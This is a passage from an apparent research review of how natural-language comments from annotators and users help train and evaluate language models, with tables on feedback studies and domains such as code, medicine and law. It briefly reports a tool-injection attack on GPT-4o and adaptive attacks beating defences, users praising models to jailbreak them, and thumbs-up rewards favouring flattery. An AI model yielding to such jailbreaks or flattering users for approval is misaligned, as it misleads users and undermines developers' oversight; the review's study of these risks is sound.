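| 50 | 30 − 5 = 25 | 47.5 − 45 = 2.5 |

The receptive model improves more when annotators are good, but gains almost nothing when they are unreliable. Tests that use only correct comments would favour the receptive model every time, so developers should include some wrong comments and check that the model rejects them.

Deliberately harmful comments are a more serious danger for models that act on feedback automatically. Tayal and colleagues report that one injection attack on a model's software tools succeeded 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o, and that in another test, attackers who adapted their methods got past all eight defences. GPT-4o is now an old model, but anyone who trains on comments from strangers has to consider the possibility of such attacks.

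The model never sees the comments during ILF fine-tuning, so ILF doesn't directly teach it to obey them, but it can still learn an annotator's mistakes. If an annotator wrongly claims that a summary has the wrong date, step 4 favours the refinement that changes the date, and the model then trains on a false summary. Asking people to compare each chosen refinement with the original would catch some of these errors and add about a third to the cost of the comments. In the Reddit summary experiment, people preferred the original in about 30% of cases, counting ties as half, so this check could have removed many poor examples from the training data.

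## How useful are comments that users make unasked?

People who use chatbots often react to an answer in their next message, and these reactions take no annotator time. This naturally occurring feedback often points to a problem that the model would not have fixed by itself. But only about half of it is useful for improving answers to other people, and researchers disagree about whether using it makes answers better overall.

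### Five kinds of reaction

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these comments into five types. One author read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models, and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 such comments. The examples in the table are invented replies to the summary "AI can change industries".

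| Type | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I wanted the article's whole argument" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, it also warns about ethics. Add that" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's not what the article says" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Does it mention any risks?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

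Only 18 of the comments give the correction. Rephrased requests and requests for clarification make up 60%, and a developer has to infer from them whether anything was wrong with the answer and, if so, what. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, but the user may have been happy with the plot and moved on to the next step.

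Of the 223 conversations, 77 (35%) contained at least one comment. Only about a third of the million conversations went beyond a single exchange, so the share among all conversations is closer to 12%. Liu and colleagues found far more feedback in WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 randomly chosen conversations. The sample is small, and a looser definition of feedback probably explains part of the gap.

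Don-Yehiya and colleagues believe that people comment more as models improve, because they expect more of the models and talk to them more naturally. In 100 conversations with the 2019 chatbot that asked users what it should have said, users made only 11 unprompted comments, although the chatbot made 48 errors. But people use LMSYS's site to compare models, which gives them an unusual reason to criticise.

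### Finding the comments

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral, to read the conversations because a million were too many for people to read. They described the five types in the prompt and told the model to copy out each passage that fit one of them and name the type. A program then discarded any passage that didn't appear in the user's messages.

Mixtral marked 134 passages in the hand-read conversations, and 58 of them matched a comment the human reader had found. So 43% of the marked passages were right (precision), and Mixtral found 58% of the real comments (recall). At the same precision, about 75,000 of the 173,859 passages it marked in the whole collection would be real comments. Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, got a general answer, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for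 clarification, but the human reader considered it a new question. Human annotators also disagree about such cases, and two of them reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether a passage was feedback.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples and tested it with GPT-4o-mini on conversations in which they had labelled every user message. Compared with the earlier prompt, precision fell from 76% to 61%, but recall rose from 27% to 36% and accuracy at naming the exact type rose from 22% to 49%. These results are poor, but they come from small models that are now old, so current models can probably do better.

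### Who comments and who stays silent

Users who leave after a bad first answer don't comment, so the comments come only from people who thought it worth continuing. Those people also have more reason to criticise than to praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, whereas thanking it achieves little. The comments they extracted include about 15 times as many negative ones as positive ones. Like and dislike buttons don't solve the problem because, according to *UXBench* (2026), users seldom press them, as doing so hardly helps with their task.

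Users' silence is hard to interpret. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 cases in WildChat in which an assistant proposed how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted only 7.3% of the proposals. They went along with another 41.3% without saying so, and neither acknowledged nor built on 24.3%. A developer who treated every unacknowledged answer as a failure would therefore often be wrong.

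What users do with an answer also indicates its quality more reliably for some tasks than for others. People copy good answers to factual questions into their documents, but as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) observes, they rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) scores only reactions that are clear verdicts on the result, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for one that is exactly right. It excludes sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort.

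Even clear praise can mislead developers. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. Some of these users were using praise to encourage the model to break its safety rules, which is known as "jailbreaking". A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some answers the model should not have given, much as OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings may have favoured flattery.

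Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 answers that users had praised, and a human annotator preferred the trained version's answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the untrained versions had never learned to act as assistants, so training on almost any decent chatbot answers might have helped.

### The case against using the comments

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. From each of the two collections, they took 1,000 exchanges in which the user had criticised an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those that wrote the original answers, answer each request twice, once given only the request and once also given the original answer and the user's comment. A reward model then scored the answers, either with the comment in its input or without it. The table shows how often the first-named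 answer scored higher.

| Answers compared | LMSYS, comment shown | LMSYS, comment hidden | WildChat, comment shown | WildChat, comment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Using the comment against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Using the comment against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The low figures of 19% and 9% come from an unfair test, because the reward model saw only the user's first request. If a user asks for a description of a town and then writes "shorter, please", such a model can mark down a short answer as incomplete. The 48% and 44% are more informative because the reward model was also given the user's complaint, and it still didn't favour the answers that used it.

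The two methods differed in more than the comment. The model that used the comment also received a weak first answer and may have kept some of its faults, while the other model started from scratch.

Training gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time. GPT-4 then scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

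| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the long ones, where Mistral lost more than a third of its score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid follows the requests less closely. The models may therefore have learned something real from the complaints that didn't suit this test.

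### The reply: blame the judge

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the comments are useful and the evaluation is flawed. They had a model revise the same flawed answer with and without the comment, which avoids one problem with the earlier experiment.

They first had a language model plant errors in good answers to difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. The model reversed cause and effect, removed an essential detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a piece of logic. For example, it could cut the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. The model also wrote short, casual comments in the style of a hurried user. The researchers then repeated the test on 1,000 real comments.

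The comments helped models deal with the fault at issue. With real comments, the success rate rose by 19 percentage points for the large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and by 27 for the small one, Qwen3-8B. Vaguer comments helped less. In tests with planted errors, a comment that gave the correction raised the small model's success rate by about 32 percentage points, one that only described the problem raised it by 17, and a comment of just "wrong" raised it by 10.

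Yet when an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of real answers, it preferred the ones made without the comment, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one, with the rest tied. The judge may not have been mistaken, since both revisions may have solved the problem. The researchers therefore looked at just the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had solved the problem.

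| Revising model and data | Cases | Judge chose the solved version | Judge chose the unsolved version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Small model, planted errors | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Large model, real comments | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Small model, real comments | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

When a planted error was the only change, the judge preferred the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time. But revisions differ in many ways at once, and those made without a comment contained more changes of style and fewer of substance than those made with one. The researchers conclude that polish distracts the judge. They also tried revising an answer twice, using the comment only the second time, so that it would have both the polish and the correction. In 123 cases this solved a problem that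 two revisions without the comment had not, but the judge chose the solved version only 34.2% of the time.

The title makes the bolder claim that the comments contain something language models can't detect. The evidence is that Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, was right 87.7% of the time about problems it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time about problems it could fix only with a comment. The drop is real, but 72.2% is too high to show that models can't detect what the comments contain. It may also have occurred because some problems are harder both to fix and to judge.

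### Does the reply hold up?

The planted errors are good evidence against the judge because the right answer is known. A person also checked 94 of the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem, and agreed closely with them (a kappa of 0.81). The judge picked the version with a known error 39% of the time, so it is a poor way to measure the value of a correction.

The real conversations are much weaker evidence, because the verdict "solved" is unreliable there. In 63 human checks, kappa between the person and the model was only 0.24. If each called 60% of revisions solved, roughly the average in this experiment, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 64% of the time. Each case in the table depends on two such verdicts, one "solved" and one "unsolved". If each verdict had an independent 64% chance of being right, both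 would be right in only about 40% of cases.

The judge's choices are further evidence of this. In the 215 real cases where only the comment had supposedly led the large model to a solution, the judge chose the revision made with the comment 34% of the time, compared with about 32% in the other 785, so the supposed solution made almost no difference. With planted errors, the corresponding figures are 55% and 24%. Either the judge is far worse at recognising real faults than planted ones, or many of the "solved" cases weren't solved. For the small model, the figures on real comments are 54% and 28%, which suggests that the "solved" verdicts for that model were at least partly right.

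"Solved" also means only that the revision did what the comment asked, even if the request was unwise, so a model that has read the comment has an obvious advantage. The judge that compared the revisions didn't see the comment. Leaving it out is reasonable for a planted error, which is wrong whatever the user thinks, but less reasonable for an unspoken wish.

The researchers found it too difficult to have people compare the revisions, because the answers were long and covered many subjects. The experiment therefore shows that comments change which faults a model addresses, but not that readers prefer the results. It also tested only revision, so it doesn't explain why training on complaints lowered the WildBench scores. A better test of both sides' claims would be to ask the users who made the comments to choose between the two revisions without knowing which was which.

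### One user's taste and one user's mistake

A comment that improves the answer for one user can make it worse for others. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta shouldn't automatically get a vegan recipe. Before the reply's test on real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash judged which comments would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It accepted 47.9% of them. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions thought 86.1% were right.

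The reply's results for real conversations therefore apply only to the half of the comments that a model had judged generally useful, whereas Liu and colleagues did not filter theirs. This difference could explain some of their disagreement. A chatbot can still use the rejected comments when it talks to the users who made them, for example by remembering that a user is vegan.

Users are also sometimes wrong, and neither side's measurements would detect this. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a revision that agrees has addressed the comment, so the comment counts as solved. Paid annotators make mistakes too, but a developer can choose them for their expertise and ask several of them about the same answer. A user's comment usually comes from one person of unknown expertise. The developer can check a factual correction against a source, or test a correction to a program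 by running the code, but often has no similar check for advice or style.

### Learning different things from different comments

The simplest way to train on users' reactions is not to sort them at all. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model was to write each token of its answer before and after it sees the user's next message. For an answer y to a conversation x, followed by the message o, token i gets the value

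Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ],

where π is the probability that the model assigns. Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO and gets "YES, water is wet." The user objects, and the extra words become less probable in hindsight. If the probability of the token after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, its value is log(1/6), or about −1.8. An irrelevant message should change the probabilities very little, so it should do little harm. A false complaint that the model believes will change them just as a true one does.

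Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, argue that a single message can contain several points that call for different treatment. They have the model split the message into separate points and compare each one with the original request. Let V(x) be the set of all fully valid answers to the request x, and V(x; c) the valid answers that also satisfy the point c. There are three possibilities:

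- **Fix:** V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer has to satisfy the point, so the model should learn it as a general habit.
- **Spec:** V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. The point is compatible with the request but optional, so the model should apply it only where it fits.
- **Null:** the point is unclear, irrelevant, in conflict with the request, or a new request, and the model should learn nothing from it.

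Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article's argument, then replies, "You left out the ethical concerns. Use bullet points. And write me a poem about robots." The first point is a Fix, the second a Spec and the third a Null. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in real WildChat comments as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

The method trains two small add-ons to the model. One learns the Fix points as default behaviour. The other reads each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests an optional improvement, which the model then makes. Both studies trained Qwen3-8B on real conversations from WildChat:

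| Study and training | Following checkable instructions | Win rate on general requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, before | 83.9 | 49.3 | 62.5 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, whole messages | 85.0 | 51.9 | 63.3 |
| Li and colleagues, before | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Li and colleagues, whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Li and colleagues, sorted points | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

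Sorting the comments helped in the second study, but the two studies got different results with unsorted comments. Li and colleagues ran the other study's method themselves, using a different selection of comments and training only a small set of added parameters, so their results may understate how well it works. The gain in following instructions is the most convincing result because a program can check it, for example by counting the words in an answer, without relying on an LLM judge that might overlook a correction.

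Sorting the points requires the original request, because a point such as "Use bullet points" is optional unless the user asked for bullet points. When Li and colleagues hid the request from the model that sorted the points, a second model's gain on general requests fell from 2.5 percentage points to almost nothing. The sorting doesn't check points against any outside source, so a confident false correction can still be labeled a Fix. Another language model agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels on real comments, but no people checked the labels.

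The same study gives a reason to distrust experiments with simulated users. A language model judged whether each comment was relevant to the answer, gave evidence of a problem, was specific, and could be acted on. It judged that 97.0% of simulated comments met all four conditions, compared with 50.4% of real ones. The difference was almost as large when the researchers compared similar tasks.

### Privacy

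A user's comment is of little use without the conversation around it. "No, the other one" means nothing unless the developer also keeps the request and the answer, which may contain a medical history, a contract or a colleague's name. Privacy is much less of a problem with paid annotators, who usually comment on material that the developer chose. Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations could leak private information. Removing names helps, but details such as a rare illness and a small town can still identify someone, and removing those too may make the comment impossible to interpret.

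Asking for permission protects users better, but it also changes whose comments the developer gets. WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. Someone with a confidential legal question had good reason to go elsewhere, and collecting more conversations on the same terms wouldn't add that person's comments.

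## In which domains does the format work well?

Comments are most useful where a reader can explain what is wrong with an output and a cheaper method can't. Four conditions favour them over scores and rankings:

1. Quality has many sides, and nobody can list them all beforehand.
2. No automatic check settles whether an output is correct.
3. The person judging the output can name the fault.
4. Outputs are few, or errors are costly enough to justify the time.

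These conditions are a proposal, and no experiment has tested them together. If people can list all the criteria, separate ratings for each are easier to compare than comments. If a program can check the answer, a person's opinion of its correctness adds little. If an evaluator can only write that something feels "slightly off", as OpenAI's testers did, a developer learns little more from the comment than from a low rating.

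The last condition needs some care, because comments can be worth their cost even when outputs are numerous and each error is trivial. Suppose a comment costs C and has a probability q of revealing a fault that a cheaper method would miss. If fixing the fault prevents N errors that cost L each, the comment is worth collecting when

q × N × L > C.

When outputs are numerous, developers should collect comments on a sample. If a fault costs one cent in each of 100,000 outputs, and a $4 comment has a 1% chance of revealing it, the expected saving is 0.01 × 100,000 × $0.01 = $10, which is more than the comment costs. Commenting on all 100,000 outputs would cost $400,000 to prevent $1,000 of damage.

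### Writing code

Natural-language feedback can be useful for code even though tests can show whether a program works, because a failed test doesn't explain how to fix the program. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) found that human-written feedback could help with that.

In one study, CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, wrote 30 programs for each of 974 Python tasks meant for beginners. Each task came with three unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check the result. For 321 tasks, none of the 30 programs passed. For these tasks, annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, wrote a comment on it, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. One program was supposed to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list but added the three smallest numbers of any kind,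 so the annotator commented that it should ignore zero and negative numbers.

The researchers used imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which Scheurer and colleagues also applied to summaries. They trained a second copy of the model to repair programs, using comments and human repairs from 44 tasks. Given comments on failed programs from 128 other tasks, this copy produced at least one working repair for 78 of the tasks. They then fine-tuned the original model on one working repair per task and tested it on 100 new tasks. The table compares the result with results from training on other data for the same tasks.

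| Training data | Programs that passed | At least one of ten passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs guided by human comments | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

With only 100 test tasks, the rates in the middle column have standard errors of up to about 5 points. The 10-point gain over the untrained model is fairly convincing, but the 3-point lead over human repairs could easily be due to chance. The method also relied on human repairs to train the repair model. Chen and colleagues count 122 comments, but this leaves out the 50 that produced no working repair, so annotators wrote 172 in total.

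If comments and human repairs work equally well, comments are preferable only if they are cheaper. The researchers measured the two together, at an average of 27 minutes and $23 per program, so their figures don't show whether comments are cheaper.

The comparison with model-written comments is confounded because InstructGPT also wrote the repairs. A sample of 50 comments from each source gives more direct evidence. Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and were always relevant. InstructGPT's addressed 1.1, and 14% of them identified nothing to fix in programs that had failed the tests. But the repair model succeeded less often when a comment addressed more bugs.

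These results come from small, old models. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human-written and model-written comments to narrow, and a year later OpenAI's CriticGPT was catching more bugs than paid reviewers. Models now solve most beginner-level problems without help. Developers can also use test results as rewards in reinforcement learning, which requires no comments.

A model learns nothing from test results alone when every attempt fails. GOLF addresses this problem with critiques from a language model, while the 2023 experiment collected human comments on such tasks. Human comments are therefore likely to be most valuable on problems that neither the model nor an automatic critic can solve.

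Tests also don't measure many qualities of a program. A program can pass every test and still store passwords unencrypted or be too convoluted to change safely. An experienced programmer could point out either fault in a sentence, but the 2023 experiment measured only whether programs passed their tests.

### Creative writing

No test can show that a paragraph is dull, but professional writers are good at explaining why one is. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, began by asking eight trained writers to edit 200 paragraphs by language models and to describe each problem in their own words. The writers made about 1,600 edits and used 50 different labels, many of which overlapped. For example, one writer used "Show don't tell" for the kind of problem that another called "Unnecessary because implied".

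The researchers merged the labels into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, overly ornate prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. They kept a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it. Eighteen writers then edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and assigned a category to each of their 8,035 edits. They could also choose "Other" and name a new problem, but did so only 10 times.

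Nobody had a complete list of faults at the start, but 200 paragraphs were enough to produce one that the writers found adequate. Free comments may therefore be most useful early in a project, before developers know which categories they need. The list was probably less complete than the low use of "Other" suggests, because the writers had been trained in the seven categories and some of these, such as awkward wording, are broad enough to cover almost any fault. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and the edits changed particular phrases or sentences. Editing could therefore improve every sentence of a story without fixing its main fault, such as a predictable plot.

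Editing was also fairly cheap. The writer earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs in about three hours, or $4 and about seven minutes per paragraph. Paragraphs received 7.6 edits on average, so each edit took less than a minute, including the reading. A labelled edit shows where the fault is, what kind it is and how to correct it, but a developer would still need a comment to learn why the writer thought a particular image was a cliché.

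The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one example from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the score of a paragraph about waiting in a car during a rainstorm rose from 3.3 to 7.0. Writers scored their own edits, so such gains aren't independent evidence. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts to compare versions, the experts generally preferred writer-edited paragraphs to model-edited ones, and model-edited paragraphs to unedited ones.

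A pairwise comparison would have hidden any faults that both texts shared, which is one reason why Chakrabarty and colleagues collected edits instead.

People without professional training can also name faults in short stories. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) took 326 stories and made three damaged versions of each: one translated into German and back ten times, one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, and one with a sentence deleted. Sixty-four fluent English speakers wrote 5,754 comments on a selection of the original and damaged stories. Most of the faults were therefore planted by the researchers rather than made by a language model.

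The comments matched the faults planted in the stories. People complained more about clarity when a story had been translated, about the order of events when sentences had been swapped, and about missing details when a sentence had been removed. Gemini 1.5 Flash sorted the comments into categories, and its label matched the researcher's for 84% of the 480 pieces of feedback checked. Because this result describes the comments as a group, it doesn't show how many people found the planted fault in a given story.

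The comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about nine words, partly because annotators could write "n/a" if they saw no fault. The median time per item was 82.3 seconds, less than half the average for a comment on a Reddit summary. In those 82.3 seconds, annotators read the story, wrote a comment, read a model's feedback on the same story, and answered multiple-choice questions about it. The comment alone must have taken less time, and typing nine words takes about 14 seconds at 40 words a minute. Short texts with obvious faults can therefore be much quicker to comment on than the summaries were.

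The annotators agreed less about whether a model was right to call a story perfect (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than about whether its feedback would fix the story's biggest problem (0.33) or was specific to the story (0.61). A developer who wants to know when a text is good enough should therefore ask several people.

Rashkin and colleagues also conclude that models often miss the biggest problem in a story. GPT-4, for example, scored 0.83 for correct suggestions and 0.76 for fixing the biggest problem. The second score is too low because it counts "I don't see any big problems in the story" as a failure by the model. These models are also at least two years old. Ye and Benton's experiment suggests that newer ones can supply useful criticism of stories for training, but people didn't judge the results.

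### Teaching

Teachers routinely comment on writing, though usually that of students. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) examines teachers' comments on 1,966 paragraphs from university courses in composition, English as a second language and fiction. It sorts the comments by whether they explain the assignment, explain a concept, ask for more detail, ask for clarification, point out a mistake, give praise or do something else. After four rounds of practice, two coders reached a kappa of 0.77, so people can sort such comments quite reliably.

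Six language models then commented on the same paragraphs. Most of them used most of the types of comment, but in different proportions from the teachers. One student's paragraph listed things she loved sharing with her twin. The teacher asked how the details worked together to develop one central idea, and who the essay was for. Gemini 2 Flash suggested varying the sentences that began with "I love". Both comments are fair, but following Gemini's advice would still leave the paragraph without a central idea.

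Teachers also changed what they commented on between drafts and between stronger and weaker students, and no model matched them in this. A rubric that applies the same criteria to every student would lose some of that flexibility. But the evidence comes from only three teachers, and the comparison measures what they commented on, not how much their students learned.

The main lesson is that developers should tell annotators how they plan to use the comments. A list of misspelled words is accurate but nearly useless if a model's report needs a new argument. Praise may encourage a student to keep writing, but a developer needs to know which feature of the output to preserve.

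### Medicine

Medical advice can go wrong in many ways, some of them dangerous. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) records physicians' judgement as criteria instead of free comments. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation.

As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion describes one thing that a response should or shouldn't do and carries positive or negative points. A grader decides whether the response meets it. In an invented example, criteria for a question about chest pain might award 10 points for advising emergency care and 4 for asking when the pain began, and deduct 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A response that advises emergency care and recommends a drug, but asks neither question, would get 2 points.

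Unlike a comment, which usually describes one response, a criterion applies to every response to the same question. Once physicians have written the criteria, a language model can do the grading, and a developer can test a new model without asking the physicians again. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, who works on another medical evaluation, MedHELM, called grading against physicians' criteria "a very good way" to evaluate models.

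Other people can also check the criteria against medical guidelines. *Position* (2026) checks the 1,135 criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional. Of these, 150 concern non-medical matters such as formatting. Guidelines support 881 of the other 985 (89%) and contradict 28. A language model did much of the checking, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%.

Physicians still disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranges from 55% to 75%. Physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases it analysed, where each case is one criterion applied to one response. They considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. The kappa is therefore only about (0.775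 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

A few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. By contrast, one of the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues was consistently stricter than the others.

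Missing information explains a little more. A separate group of physicians' judgements had classified some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when the conversation was unclear, but no more often when the medicine itself was uncertain. Classifying cases this way explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

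Written comments could help explain why physicians disagree about whether a criterion is met. In 94% of cases only two physicians judged the criterion, so a typical disagreement is one "met" and one "not met", with no reasons given. A comment such as "Depends on whether she's pregnant" would show that the physicians had filled in a missing fact differently. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest having physicians mark the cases where missing context or ambiguous wording causes problems. Asking for written reasons only in disputed cases would save physicians more than three quarters of the writing.

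Criteria lose other information as well. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians write and weight HealthBench's criteria without a clear rationale for ranking one above another. A grader also can't record a fault that isn't on the list. If a response meets all eleven criteria but confuses two drugs with similar names, it still gets a full score. Longer lists reduce this risk, and *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria for every case, but even a long list can miss faults that its writers didn't anticipate.

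A simpler clinical evaluation also shows that comments would help when evaluators judge whether an answer contains false information. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment. They preferred the physician's answer in 97% to 100% of cases and agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.943). But they agreed much less about which answers contained false information (0.486). The expert found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23.

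A vote was enough to show which answers were better, but not which statements were false. In at least 16 of ChatGPT's answers, the expert saw an error that the advanced evaluator didn't. If the expert had written down each false statement, someone could have checked who was right.

There is little direct evidence about free-form comments in medicine. *COACH meets QUORUM* collected expert comments, and its developers learned more from them than from the ratings. But the study was small and didn't test criteria on the same advice, so it shows that experts' comments are useful but doesn't show that they would catch more dangerous errors than a good set of criteria.

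### Law and other expert work

Natural-language feedback should work well in law. A contract can fail because of one missing clause, what counts as a fault depends on the client's situation, and lawyers are used to explaining objections in writing. But evidence that lawyers' comments improve a model, or reveal more than their ratings do, is hard to find.

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) show how experts can evaluate legal output in a more structured way. They used DeepSeek V3 to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues, with the facts, the sources cited, the judge's reasoning and the outcome for each. Two people with doctorates in tax law checked the system on 50 judgments. Both annotated 20 independently, and they split the other 30. The researchers compared the experts' annotations with the model's and had the experts score its free-text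 passages, but didn't collect free comments.

Checking part of the output didn't require an expert. A program compared the model's citations with those in the original judgment and removed any it couldn't find there. Such a program can catch an invented case, but it can't detect when the model has misunderstood why the judge cited a real one, a mistake that a tax lawyer could explain in a sentence.

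The collection is too large for experts to comment on every judgment. The system processed about 330,000 judgments at roughly $0.0035 each, or about $1,200 in total. At ten minutes per judgment, expert comments would take 55,000 hours. A sample would be enough to find common mistakes, and experts could give longer comments on the few judgments that a lawyer intended to rely on in court.

Results from other expert work are mixed. Translators can mark and weight most faults under MQM, but the quality of a research proposal is harder to capture in a list of faults. A rubric built from one reviewer's comments predicted that reviewer's other comments poorly, which suggests that the rubric left out some of the reviewer's expertise.

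### Where a check or a vote is cheaper

Written comments are most clearly unnecessary for mathematics problems with known answers. A program can compare thousands of answers with the correct ones in seconds, so a written judgement that an answer is wrong adds nothing. Wang and colleagues found that an invalid derivation seldom leads to the right answer, so checking answers also catches most invalid derivations.

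A comment becomes useful when it identifies the first wrong step, as in Xu and colleagues' five-step example. Comments are also more useful for written proofs, which may have no final number to compare and whose argument the reader has to judge. The commenter must understand the proof, so good comments on advanced mathematics are scarce and expensive.

Votes suit large consumer comparisons of chatbots better than written feedback does. No program can determine which of two answers people will like, but thousands of users can choose quickly, and their votes produce a ranking. Many of them would leave if they had to explain each choice.

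A site could instead ask one voter in a hundred for a reason. It would then get up to 100 comments from 10,000 votes, enough to reveal most of the common faults. The GPT-4o update shows why the reasons matter, since users' approval of that model didn't reveal that it was flattering them.

### The conditions by domain

In the table, a "yes" in any of the first four columns after the domain is a reason to use comments. Entries with an asterisk are based on an experiment or a collection of human judgements, and the rest are based on argument. Few studies have tried several formats on the same outputs, so there is less evidence for the recommended formats than for the conditions.

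| Domain | Criteria hard to list | Needs a human reader | Faults can be named | Worth the time | Favoured format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' programs | No | No* | Yes* | When every attempt fails | Tests, plus comments on repeated failures* |
| Short summaries | No* | Yes | Yes* | For some training | Comparisons plus comments* |
| Translation | No* | Yes | Yes* | For diagnosis | Marked errors* |
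| Creative writing | Yes, at first* | Yes | Yes* | For a sample | Comments, then labelled edits |
| Teaching | Partly | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Comments suited to the learner |
| Medical advice | Partly | Mostly | Often, with disputes* | Yes | Criteria, plus comments on disputed cases |
| Legal work | Yes | Except for some citation errors | Probably | For important documents | Expert comments, plus citation checks |
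| Mathematics with known answers | No | No* | Yes | Rarely | Automatic checks |
| Consumer chatbots | Yes | Yes | Not always | For a sample | Votes, plus reasons from a sample |
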